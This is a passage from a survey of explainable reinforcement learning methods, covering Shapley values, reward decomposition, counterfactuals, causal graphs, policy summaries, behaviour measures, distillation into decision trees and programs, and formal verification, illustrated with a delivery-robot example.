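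To measure how features affect performance, Beechey and colleagues hide some of them from the agent in the state under study, let it act on the rest, and compute the return it would get. Knowing a feature can lower the return. In a simulated taxi task, knowing the destination had a negative value when the taxi still had to collect its passenger, because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location tends to drive to the destination. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) extended the theory to cover behaviour, outcomes and predictions together.

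The computation needed for exact Shapley values doubles with every additional feature. With 36 features there are about 69 billion combinations, and each requires an average over all states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) therefore trains two additional networks. The first receives states with some features hidden and learns to predict what the agent will do on average. The second learns to output the Shapley values directly, so that for any set of features they add up to the first network's predictions. On a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features, the average squared error fell below 0.01. On a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training took about as long as it did with 24 features.

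Nobody can compute the exact values for the larger game, so the success there shows only that the second network's outputs match the first's, which may be wrong. One example does look sensible, since the features of three informative guesses got most of the credit, while a redundant guess and the unused rows got almost none. Camera images remain a problem because they have thousands of features, and researchers would have to group pixels into objects before anyone could understand the result.

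### Reward decomposition

Neither saliency nor Shapley values for behaviour show what the agent expected to achieve. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed that designers split the reward into meaningful parts before training. The agent then learns a separate Q-value for each part and chooses the action with the highest total. The Q-values must all be based on the same future behaviour, or they would describe different policies and the total would be wrong.

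Suppose a new version of the delivery robot gets separate rewards for progress, battery use and collisions, and its learned values at the junction are these:

| Part | Short corridor | Long corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| Battery | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Collisions | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | +1 |

The robot takes the short corridor because it predicts more progress and less battery use there, although it also predicts more collisions. People can read a full list of three such factors, but they would need a selection from a list of twenty. The *minimal sufficient explanation* is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here, progress and battery use are worth 2 each and collisions are a disadvantage of 3, so the explanation has to include both advantages.

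*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) adds a matching set of disadvantages, which shows why the explanation can't be any shorter. Without the smallest advantage in the set, the advantages total 4 − 2 = 2. The collision disadvantage alone is 3, which exceeds that total, so both advantages are necessary.

The idea of a smallest sufficient set comes from Khan and colleagues' work on planners, but their program needed a complete model of the environment. Reward decomposition works with learned values, including those of agents that see only a screen. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher, where the player protects a garden. The agent moved left without firing. Its reward had two parts, and the gopher part counted 0.396 for this action while the ground part counted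 0.047 against it.

These figures have high fidelity in that the agent compares the same numbers when it chooses an action, but they can still be bad estimates. If the robot drove into people in the dark, its decomposed values would show that it expected hardly any collisions there. An investigator could then see that the collision estimate was wrong, but not that the lamps caused the error. Milani and colleagues note that developers would need another method to find out which training experiences produced a bad estimate.

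The method's main practical drawback is that designers have to split the reward in advance, and some rewards have no natural parts, such as 1 point for winning at chess and nothing otherwise. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) loosens this requirement. Its agent predicts quantities that people can name, and a network combines them into a Q-value, not necessarily by adding them. The paper extends minimal sufficient explanations to this case.

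MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied the method to actor-critic agents, in which one part selects actions and another estimates their value. They used the separate estimates to find out why an agent was failing to learn. The estimates explain a single action less directly in these agents, because the part that produces them doesn't choose the action.

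### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual state is a situation similar to the actual one in which the agent would have acted differently. For the robot, "the same junction with the lamps off" is a good counterfactual, but "a different floor on a Sunday" changes too much to be useful, even if the robot would turn the other way there. Researchers therefore look for a *minimal* change, meaning small changes to few features. The first such methods for agents, including one by Olson and colleagues for Atari games, used neural networks to generate images of the altered situation.

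A counterfactual state may differ only slightly from the original and still be impossible for the agent to reach. Moving one wall would change little in the robot's map, but the robot has no action that moves walls. A *reachable* counterfactual is one the agent could get to from the original state, preferably within a few steps. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes a software library called EARL that includes both approaches.

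The generative method in the library, GANterfactual-RL, groups recorded states by the action the agent chose in them and trains a network to convert a state from one group into a realistic member of another. The other three methods are versions of RACCER, which searches a simulator, favoring states that are few actions away and that the agent's policy would probably lead to and would reach reliably despite chance events. The basic version searches a tree of possible future actions. RACCER-Advance replaces the tree with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and searches for alternative past actions that would have led to a different decision now.

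Gajcin and colleagues tested all four on an agent that moves bikes between five stations in a simulated hire scheme, where 38 features describe each state. They selected 100 states in which the choice of action mattered a lot.

| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training beforehand | 50,000 seconds | None | None | None |
| Time per explanation | Under 1 millisecond | 191 seconds | 35 seconds | 71 seconds |
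| Features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every method found a counterfactual for 99 of the 100 states. The generative method sometimes produced impossible ones, such as a station with more bikes than it can hold. The searches avoid this because every state they find comes from the simulator.

All of the methods changed many features. Even the basic version of RACCER changed about 12 of the 38, and a manager who reads a list of 12 differences won't know which of them mattered. The test also accepted any change of action, so a state where the agent moves eight bikes instead of seven could count as a success. EARL makes the methods easier to compare, but it doesn't yet give users short explanations. Saulières still describes counterfactual methods as under-represented in the field.

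Counterfactuals have an advantage over the other methods because anyone with access to the policy can check them by running it in the altered state. But requiring that state to be reachable can hide faults. If the motion sensors in the simulated building always work, people there never stand in the dark, so a search limited to reachable states will never find the situation in which the robot is dangerous.

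### Causal models

Madumal and colleagues (2020) used an action influence model to explain how an action leads to its results, which a counterfactual state doesn't show. The model is a graph whose points are named variables and whose arrows represent the effects of particular actions. For the robot, an expert might draw arrows from contact with people to collisions and from collisions to reward, and attach the choice of corridor to the first arrow. A program then learns the strength of each effect from recorded trips. It answers "why the long corridor?" by following the arrows from the action to the reward, and "why not the short one?" by predicting the same chain for the short corridor and comparing the two.

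The explanation can only be as good as the expert's graph. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) adds that the original model handles only a limited list of actions. A 2023 version by Yu and colleagues learns the graph from data and removes that limit, but its statistical tests become very slow as the number of variables grows. Zhang and colleagues also argue that tying arrows to actions helps little in strategy games, where an arrow from attacking units to a damaged enemy base shows players nothing they can't already see on the screen.

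CausalXRL drops the link to actions and learns arrows between variables:

1. Experts choose variables that people understand, such as the number of units of each type in a strategy game.
2. The program replays recorded episodes and notes how the variables change.
3. For each pair of variables, it fits a model that predicts the change in one from the level of the other, taking the remaining variables into account. The model is a sum of many small decision trees.
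4. It uses the model to estimate what would happen if the supposed cause were higher and everything else stayed the same.
5. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of these estimates point in the same direction.

The result is a graph for the whole set of episodes. Repeating the last two steps for a single moment gives a local graph that shows the strength of each effect. In the strategy game MicroRTS, one local graph linked the blue player's new barracks to more blue archers, and more blue archers to fewer red heavy units. A few game steps later, an archer from the barracks destroyed a red heavy unit.

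Zhang and colleagues tested the local graphs' fidelity by using them to predict the agent's actions. In a simplified MicroRTS, the graphs predicted 86.0% correctly, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary decision tree. In a simple pole-balancing task, the tree did better, with 94.1% correct compared with 91.4% for the graphs. The test included only moments for which the method had found a cause of the action, so accuracy across all moments may be lower. The method built a graph of 14 variables in half a second, while two standard algorithms took 7 and 21 seconds.

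Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as models of the agent's behaviour, not of what its network computes. Some of the arrows describe the game more than the agent, since more barracks let any player build more units. Reading the arrows as causes also assumes that the list of variables includes everything relevant. If the experts list people but not lamps, the program will draw an arrow from people to the long corridor, the same mistake made by the observer who watched 100 trips. Adding lamps would help only if the records included trips on which light and people didn't coincide.

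## What is the agent's strategy, and which moments decide the result?

An operator who takes over the delivery robot needs to know how it generally behaves, and learning this from explanations of single turns would take weeks. Watching recordings is also slow, because most of the footage shows the robot driving along an empty corridor. An accident investigator may have only one recording but still has to work out which of the robot's actions led to the collision.

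### Choosing clips for a summary

A *policy summary* is a small selection of recordings that gives people an impression of the whole policy. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed selecting the moments at which a wrong action would cost the agent most. They measure the importance of a state by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If the robot values the two corridors at 3 and 2, the junction's score is the difference, 1. At the edge of a staircase, where staying on the landing is worth 3 and driving over the edge is worth −20, the score is 23. A summary limited to one clip would show the staircase.

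The program runs 50 simulated episodes and keeps five clips, dropping the least important one whenever it finds a more important moment. Each clip covers 40 steps, because a single action means little without context. All five clips could still show the same scene, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar clip in the summary and replaces that clip only if the new moment is more important. In tests with Ms. Pac-Man agents, both versions helped people pick the better of two agents.

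The summary doesn't show how often the robot reaches each place, which may be one trip in a hundred for the stairs and every trip for the junction. Amir and Amir want summaries to include these frequencies so that viewers don't give rare events too much weight.

A more serious problem is that the scores come from the agent's own Q-values. The robot that learned to respond to the lamps treats the corridor as clear whenever they are off, so its Q-values are 40 for the short corridor and 32 for the long one. A junction with people standing in the dark then scores 8, the same as an empty one. The program is therefore no more likely to select the junction with people, although that is the one situation in which the robot is dangerous.

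The formula can also give a high score because of an action that no competent agent would consider. A car on a straight road could always steer into the barrier, so almost every moment looks important. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) uses a later version that subtracts the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. If the robot at the stairs can also stop, at a value of 2.5, the score falls from 23 to 0.5. This version no longer flags the straight road, but it also misses the stairs, which a new operator would probably want to see.

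Amitai and Amir focused mainly on choosing between agents. The same moments often count as important for two good agents, and the agents act alike in them, so their summaries look similar even if they behave differently elsewhere. Their program, DISAGREEMENTS, lets one agent act and checks at every step what the other would do. When their choices differ, the other agent takes over for a few steps, and the program records where it ends up before returning to the point of disagreement. The agents then swap roles, because the one in control determines which situations arise.

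The program ranks each disagreement by the difference in value between the two states the agents reach, using the sum of both agents' valuations. Ranking by how strongly the agents disagree would be less useful, because a strong disagreement may barely affect the outcome. Two driving agents might each rate the other's choice very low, yet overtake the same lorry on different sides and end up in the same place.

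Viewers of any of these clips still have to find the patterns themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model to find them instead. A program turned 50 recorded episodes into sentences describing what the agent saw and did, and GPT-4 Turbo summarised them. For an agent that had to find a key and unlock a door, the summary described it as turning towards the nearest key or door and finishing in 15 to 25 steps. The agent's average was about 20 steps. The claim about the nearest key is harder to check because someone would have to move the keys around to test it. Claims drawn from saliency maps need the same kind of test. The summary also can't include anything the sentences leave out, such as whether the lamps were on.

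A summary can also list landmarks, the milestones an agent tries to reach, instead of showing clips. Saulières describes one that lists them in a partial order. For the robot, the landmarks might be leaving the post room, passing the lift and arriving at the office.

### Finding the steps that matter

A gap between Q-values is only the agent's estimate of how much a moment matters. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests a moment's importance directly by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. In Pong, an agent that has just hit the ball can move at random for a while without harm, but a random move as the ball arrives will probably lose the point.

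Cheng and colleagues train a second network, the mask, to find the steps at which random actions do no harm. At each step the mask receives the state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent acts as usual, and if it outputs 1, the agent takes a random action different from the one it had chosen. The agent's own network stays the same. The mask's objective is to

minimise |η(π) − η(π̄)|

where η is the average return, π̄ is the original policy and π is the policy with the mask applied. Steps at which the mask rarely outputs 1 count as critical. A mask that always output 0 would meet this objective perfectly and explain nothing, so the researchers add a condition that it must randomise at least a certain share of the steps.

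Training can overshoot, so that the masked agent's return swings above and below the original agent's. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues derive limits for each update. If the original return is 40 and the masked agent currently gets 30, the next version must get between 30 and 50, so the gap cannot grow beyond 10. Their implementation enforces these limits only approximately.

It also replaces the required share of random steps with a bonus for each random step. The researchers set the weight of this bonus to zero in five of the ten games they tested, so the mask was not explicitly rewarded for randomising actions in those games. The masked agents' returns differed from the originals' by 5.17% on average, but this is hard to interpret because a small difference is impressive only if many of the actions were random.

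Their fidelity test, which they took from an earlier method called EDGE, is more informative:

1. Rank the steps of a recorded trajectory by importance and select the top 10%.
2. Find the longest unbroken run of selected steps.
3. Replay the trajectory up to the start of that run, take random actions until its end, and let the agent finish the game.
4. Compute the score log(p_d) − log(p_l).

Here p_d is the change in return as a share of the largest possible change, and p_l is the length of the run as a share of the trajectory. If randomising a run of 10 steps in a 100-step trajectory changes the return by half the maximum, the score is log 0.5 − log 0.1 = 1.61. A run of 40 steps with the same effect scores 0.22, because the longer run locates the decisive moments less precisely.

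The researchers repeated the test with the top 20%, 30% and 40% of steps, using 500 trajectories per game. StateMask scored higher than EDGE and two methods based on value estimates in every game. Cheng and colleagues think the value-based methods did worse in complex games because value estimates barely change from one step to the next. However, the test favours StateMask because it measures the effects of random actions, which StateMask also uses to learn which steps matter. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025), a successor for several agents acting together, also uses random actions to test whether it has found the critical steps. Neither test shows whether the agent could have done better at a critical step, which is often what an investigator wants to know.

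Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask can also miss critical states whose effects cancel out. When people are waiting in the light, the robot with the lamp problem takes the long corridor and gets 32, while the only other action would get 20. When they are waiting in the dark, it takes the short corridor and gets 20 instead of 32. If the two situations are equally common, a mask that randomises the action in both leaves the average return unchanged. StateMask would then label both situations as uncritical, although the choice of corridor decides whether somebody gets hurt.

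Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, the method needs no Q-values and works with any agent that researchers can query, but it does need a simulator in which random actions are safe. Engineers can use the critical states as starting points for further training, as *RICE* (2024) does. For other users, a list of critical frames is not enough. Cheng and colleagues note in their later survey that people still have to look through the frames and infer the strategy themselves.

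### Looking ahead

An operator supervising an agent in real time has to decide whether to override it before knowing how the episode will end. Gozlan and Goldman's program SPOT (*SPOTting the Future*, 2026) simulates what is likely to happen next. It draws 100 actions from the agent's policy in the current state, groups identical ones and simulates the result of each. It repeats this from every resulting state to build a tree three actions deep.

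SPOT then compares how rewards, value estimates, traffic queues and other quantities develop along two paths through the tree. One path follows the most frequent action at every level. The other starts with the second most frequent action and follows the most frequent ones after that. SPOT combines the results into a recommendation to trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

Gozlan and Goldman tested SPOT on an agent that controls the traffic lights at a simulated crossroads. They blocked one lane with a stationary car, far enough back that the sensors could not detect the queue behind it. Two decisions into the blockage, SPOT recommended intervening and named a light phase that would reduce waiting. Shapley values for the same decision could show only which sensor readings had influenced the agent, and those readings looked normal.

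This shows that a forecast can include information missing from the current state, but the comparison favors SPOT. The blocked car could affect the forecast only because the simulator contained it. At a real crossroads, a simulator that relied on the same sensors would not include the car. The recommendation also came only ten seconds after the blockage began, and the case study doesn't report what SPOT would have recommended at that moment on a clear road. The agent acts every five seconds, so a tree of three actions covers 15 seconds.

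Sampling can also miss unlikely alternatives. If the agent gives its only alternative a probability of 0.1%, 100 samples will miss it about 90% of the time, and SPOT will have nothing to compare. This matters because operators need to catch agents that are confident and wrong. Gozlan and Goldman describe a way to combine trees from critical states into a summary of the whole policy, but haven't implemented it yet.

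### Patterns that serve one objective or another

Some agents pursue several objectives and let users set the balance, for instance half speed and half energy saving. Users may then want to know which of the agent's habits serve which objective. *TREX* answers this by removing one habit at a time from the training data:

1. Record 25 episodes of the agent at a chosen balance and cut them into overlapping pieces of 20 steps.
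2. Use a neural network to convert each piece into a list of numbers, and group similar pieces into clusters.
3. Train a new, smaller agent to imitate the recordings.
4. Train further imitators, each without the pieces from one cluster.
5. Compare how well they do on each objective.

One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with equal weight on speed and energy saving. Higher numbers are better for both objectives.

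| Imitator's training data | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All clusters | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Removing cluster 0 made the runner 34% faster and reduced its energy saving by 15%, so the cluster's movements seem to save energy but slow the runner down. Recordings support this, showing short, slow hops in cluster 0 and long strides in cluster 2. (The paper's discussion section states the opposite result for cluster 0, but its figures and recordings agree with each other.) Cluster 1 doesn't fit this explanation, because its recordings also show long strides, yet removing the cluster made the runner faster.

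Removing any data also leaves the imitator with less to learn from. A four-legged robot that had to cover distance in two directions did worse in both after one cluster was removed, and the researchers considered that poor training data might be the cause. Removing the same number of randomly chosen pieces would show how large this effect is. The imitators may also differ from the agent that users want to understand. Even with all the data, the HalfCheetah imitator was about 10% slower than the original agent.

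### Treating a behaviour as a number

TREX finds patterns by itself, so users can't ask about one that already worries them. Rachum and colleagues propose that users first define the pattern as a *behaviour measure*. This is any function m that takes a policy π and returns a higher number the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour.

Suppose engineers suspect that a self-driving car brakes hard too often. They pick three fixed situations in which hard braking is unnecessary and look up the probability that the policy brakes hard in each. If these are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, then

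m(π) = (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.3

A strategy can be flawed even if no single action looks wrong, as with the music service that plays one song too often. Rachum and colleagues mention a fleet of robotaxis that learned to brake too hard near cyclists, which increases the risk that another car hits the taxis from behind. Each time a taxi braked, it could look reasonable because a cyclist was nearby.

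Measures can also express comparisons. Suppose the car brakes hard with probability 0.6 beside a cyclist and 0.1 beside a parked van. We can then explain why it brakes for cyclists and not for vans by explaining why the difference between the two probabilities, 0.5, is high.

The measure depends only on the policy's probabilities in situations that somebody has fixed in advance. Engineers therefore don't have to run the agent to compute it, and they can calculate how it would respond to a tiny change in any of the network's parameters. This would make it possible to trace a behaviour back to the training records that produced it. The proposed score for record i is

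Iᵢ = ∇m(π) · ∇Lᵢ

The first gradient gives the direction of parameter change that would strengthen the behaviour. The second gives the direction in which record i pushes the parameters during training. Suppose a network has only two parameters, and the behaviour grows in the direction (2, −1). A record that pushes the parameters by (0.5, −1) scores 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, so it strengthened the behaviour. A record that pushes them by (−1, 1) scores −3, so it weakened the behaviour. Engineers could then check when the high-scoring records occurred in training and what they have in common, such as a cyclist swerving into the road.

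The score covers only the current round of training, so it leaves out the indirect effects a record may have by changing the policy and thus the experiences the agent gathers later. The formula comes from work by Hu and colleagues, who applied it to single actions and to the overall return. Rachum and colleagues also explain how to adapt two other methods. Shapley values could show how much each input feature contributes to m. A search could look for the smallest change to the policy that lowers m to a chosen level, for example from 0.3 to 0.05.

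They define the problem and the adaptations but don't implement any of the adaptations, so nobody yet knows whether the resulting explanations would be correct or useful. They did build HighJax, a version of an existing motorway simulator that makes it possible to compute these gradients. The agent drives on a four-lane road with 50 other vehicles. It earns reward for speed and for keeping to the right-hand lane, and loses 1 point for a collision.

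In their example, the agent first learned to avoid crashes by driving slowly in the right-hand lane. After about 4 million steps of training, it began to speed up and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the extra collisions. To measure this behaviour, the researchers chose six situations in which changing lanes or accelerating had led to a crash two steps later, and averaged the probabilities of the actions that had caused the crashes. This is a good test case for future methods because the researchers already knew why the agent crashed more.

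Choosing the situations is the hardest part. Rachum and colleagues give the example of measuring overtaking by the probability of pulling out 20 metres behind another car. A policy that always pulls out at 10 metres would score close to zero, even though it overtakes all the time. The choice can also hide a fault. If engineers measure how often the delivery robot drives towards waiting people, but test it only with the lamps on, they get 0, although the result with the lamps off is 1.

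## Can the whole policy be made readable and checked?

Clips, forecasts and behaviour measures each cover part of a policy, and a fault may lie in the rest. If the policy is a short program, engineers can read all of it. Suppose the delivery robot with the lamp problem ran this program at the junction:

```
if 4 × light + 0.1 × people − 2 > 0:
    take the long corridor
else:
    take the short corridor
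```

*Light* is 1 if the lamps in the short corridor are on, and *people* is 1 if somebody is waiting by the lift. Each is 0 otherwise. When the lamps are on, the sum is at least 2 and the robot takes the long way. When people are waiting and the lamps are off, the sum is −1.9 and the robot drives into them. An engineer can find this fault without watching the robot make a trip, by reading the weights and seeing that the one on people is too small to change the result. Changing the weights to 0 for light and 4 for people fixes it.

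Engineers can get a readable policy by copying a trained network or by training the readable policy directly.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The simplest way to copy a network into a tree is to record what the network does and fit the tree to the recordings. This often fails. For example, if the network keeps a robot in the middle of a corridor, the recordings contain no positions near the wall. When the tree makes a small steering error, the robot ends up in a position the recordings don't cover, and the tree makes a larger error there.

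The DAgger algorithm solves this by letting the copy act and recording what the network would have done in the states the copy reaches. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made about 40,000 copies of trained networks. On classic control tasks and simulated robots, DAgger produced better copies than plain imitation did.

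VIPER, the best-known method of this kind, also considers how costly each mistake would be. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe these steps:

1. Record several episodes, with the network in control in the first round and the latest tree in control after that.
2. Label every state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the earlier records.
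3. Draw a training set from all the records, choosing each state with a probability proportional to w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the return the network expects from its own choice.
4. Fit a decision tree to this set.
5. Repeat, and keep the tree that does best in tests.

If the network always picks the action with the highest Q-value, w(s) equals the gap HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. VIPER therefore gives the staircase far more weight than the junction.

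Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which choosing the copy that most often matches the original policy's actions would be a mistake. One copy agrees with the original in every state but one and earns nothing, because that state decides the outcome. Another disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the full return. The second copy also shows a risk in using copies as explanations, since a policy can earn almost the same return as the network while rarely taking the same actions.

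In Atari Pong, VIPER's tree won every point with 769 nodes (counting both questions and final actions), while DAgger's tree took 7,967 nodes to do the same. For a simulated two-legged runner, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189.

### Training a program

Programs can do things that a simple tree can't, such as adding up recent sensor readings. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for programs that drive a simulated racing car. Engineers first write a sketch, which fixes the general form of the program and leaves the conditions and numbers open. The search then generates variations on the current program and keeps the one whose actions are closest to those of a trained neural driver. As in VIPER, the program drives, and the method records what the neural driver would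 do in the states the program reaches. Without this step, a 12-hour search found no program that could finish a race.

Verma and colleagues print the program that controls acceleration. It uses 2 of the car's 29 sensors and sets a target engine speed of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. Anyone can read this rule, but the program contains no reason for the higher engine speed in the middle of the track.

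Because of the neural driver's role, surveys disagree about whether this method trains a readable policy or imitates an unreadable one. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) trains a program directly, without a neural policy to copy. This is difficult because swapping one branch for another changes the program's behaviour abruptly, while the usual training methods rely on small adjustments. DiPRL therefore starts with a weighted mixture of all programs up to a certain length and replaces each strict "if" with a gradual transition. Training adjusts the weights and the numbers in the conditions together.

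The mixture then has to become a single program. An earlier method, π-PRL, picks the most heavily weighted program at the end, which can discard much of what the agent has learned. If two programs have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, 40% of the mixture disappears. In a grid world with a locked door, this step cut the average return from 0.63 to 0.32. DiPRL avoids most of the loss by penalising the entropy of the weights during training:

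H = −Σ p · log p

Here p is the weight of each program. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give H = 0.67, and weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. By the end of training, nearly all the weight is on one program, so little is lost when the others go. For CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the result is a single rule with the maximum return of 500:

```
if −0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × velocity
   − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × angular velocity > 0:
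    push left
else:
    push right
```

*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) applies a related approach to factory scheduling. The program uses two conditions to choose between rules of thumb that factories already follow, such as doing the shortest job first. Even with only 100 training episodes, it produced better schedules than both the fixed rules and neural schedulers.

### Regions and logical rules

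A copy can also consist of many simple formulas, each covering one region of the state space. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, place centre points among the recorded states and assign every state to the region of its nearest centre. Each region has a linear formula that imitates the network. The method then uses the original agent's value estimates to find states where the formula's action would bring little reward, and adds new centres there.

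| Task | Network's return | Copy's return | Number of formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal on a small map | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 |
| Walking on two legs | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 |

The figures are averages over 20 runs. Placing new centres at random gave slightly higher returns in the valley and landing tasks, but needed nearly three times as many formulas. In the valley task, one run needed only three formulas, and Deproost and colleagues could follow the whole trip from them. The car backs up the left slope, turns when it is high enough, and accelerates to the right.

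Inductive logic programming produces rules in words the researchers choose. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) defines facts such as "another vehicle is in the same lane" and translates every recorded state into such facts. A program then searches for the shortest set of rules that derives the agent's recorded actions and no others. For an agent crossing a busy junction, the rules showed that it chose its speed mainly by its distance from crossing vehicles, and accelerated only if nobody was in the way.

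Veronese and colleagues compute an activation rate for each action to find out which parts of the agent's behaviour the rules capture. If the agent braked 100 times and the rules recommend braking in 80 of those states, the rate for braking is 80%. A rule that always recommended braking would score 100%, so the rate is informative only because the search also penalises rules that recommend the wrong action. Like CausalXRL's graphs, the rules can't include anything the researchers left out of their list.

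### Does readability cost performance?

Researchers often assume that a readable policy must perform worse than a network. Experiments with DiPRL by Hu and colleagues allow a direct test. Hu and colleagues trained networks with PPO, a standard method, copied those networks into trees with VIPER, and trained programs on the same tasks. They limited trees and programs to a depth of 6 and averaged the results of three runs.

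| Task | Network | Tree copied from it | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −62.6 | −67.8 | −79.9 |
| MountainCar | −98.6 | −97.1 | −110.8 |
| DoorKey (the locked door) | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| LunarLander | 283 | 164 | 260 |
| Pusher2D (pushing an object) | −87.1 | −87.9 | −78.6 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | −780 | −1,107 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze | −657 | −997 | 220 |

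On the first five tasks, the program never beats the network, and it is most clearly worse on Acrobot and MountainCar. It beats the network on the last three, two of them by a wide margin. But PPO is known to struggle on these three tasks, so the results show only that a program can beat a poorly trained network. For the maze, a fairer comparison is between DiPRL and π-PRL's mixture before π-PRL reduced it to one program. That mixture earned 363, well above DiPRL's 220.

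The racing programs were slower than the neural driver on both tracks, lapping the easier one in 61.6 seconds instead of 54.3 and the harder one in 159 instead of 110. In two-legged walking, Deproost and colleagues' copies lost 28% of the return. The claim therefore holds for several tasks that need fine control, but not for simple ones such as CartPole. Kohler and colleagues likewise found that more readable policies don't always perform worse and sometimes perform better, and that no type of policy offered the best compromise on every task. In their Atari games, trees matched the original networks more often than small networks did.

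However, those trees received a list of objects and their positions, not the screen image. VIPER's tree for Pong also started from a few numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball. The delivery robot's program needs something, usually another neural network, to turn a camera image into *people = 1*. A comparison of readable policies and networks that starts after this step leaves out the part of the task where networks are hardest to replace.

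### When a readable policy stops being readable

A tree with 9,757 nodes has 4,879 endpoints. If it is balanced, a patient person can follow one decision through about 13 questions, but they couldn't realistically read the whole tree to find out whether the runner ever does something dangerous. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this criticism of VIPER's larger trees, arguing that a computer can always list the conditions behind an action but people can't work through the policy themselves.

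Researchers call this ability *simulatability*. Kohler and colleagues measure it without human participants. They use the time a computer takes to choose one action to estimate the effort of following one decision, and the number of bytes needed to store the policy to estimate the effort of reading all of it. They first rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step Python, because otherwise fast library functions make large and small policies look alike. A large tree scores well on time but badly on size, and a small network may be easier to read in full than a very deep tree.

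These measures are easy to compute and reproduce, but they don't reflect what the steps mean. The test *people > 0.5* takes as much effort to compute as a test on an unnamed combination of sensor readings. Deproost and colleagues' walking policy has about 117 formulas with 24 inputs each, or roughly 2,900 numbers for every motor. Each formula is simple, but Deproost and colleagues concede that the boundaries between regions may be too complex to offer any insight.

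A large tree may contain branches that the agent hardly uses. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) remove or simplify parts of a tree and rerun the policy after each candidate edit to measure its return. The pruned trees were more compact and still performed well, and the method leaves a record of every change.

A more direct test of simulatability is to show people a policy and some states and ask what the agent will do. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports an experiment with 231 participants, who predicted more actions correctly with a tree than with a description in words. But they rated one version of the description as more useful than the tree, and found programs the hardest to use. People with more experience of computer science liked trees and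 programs better, so the receptionist may not be able to read a policy that its developer finds readable.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving that a policy has a certain property in every situation covered by a mathematical model. Unlike reading, it doesn't require anyone to understand the policy, and a computer can check a decision tree that is far too large for people to read.

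Suppose, for example, that a robot starts between 40 and 60 cm from a wall. Its decision tree moves it 5 cm away from the wall if the distance is below 50 cm, and 5 cm closer otherwise. After one step, a robot that started between 40 and 50 cm away is between 45 and 55 cm away, and so is one that started between 50 and 60 cm away. Any further step keeps it in that range, so it can never hit the wall. This proof covers infinitely many starting positions, but it assumes that the wheels never slip.

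Any such result depends on the policy, the property and the model of the world. The first four rows of the table come from Bastani and colleagues, and the last from Verma and colleagues.

| Policy | Property proved | Model of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired tree for a simplified Pong | It never misses the ball | Exact rules of the game, with limits on the ball's speed |
| Tree for balancing a pole on a moving cart | The pole stays up for the first 10 steps | Linear approximation of the physics |
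| Another pole-balancing tree, copied from a classical controller | The pole returns to its balanced position after a small disturbance | More precise approximation of the physics |
| Tree for Atari Pong | Small changes to any of five tested states don't change the action | None |
| Program for the racing car | Acceleration changes by less than 0.49 between steps if the engine speed has hardly varied | None |

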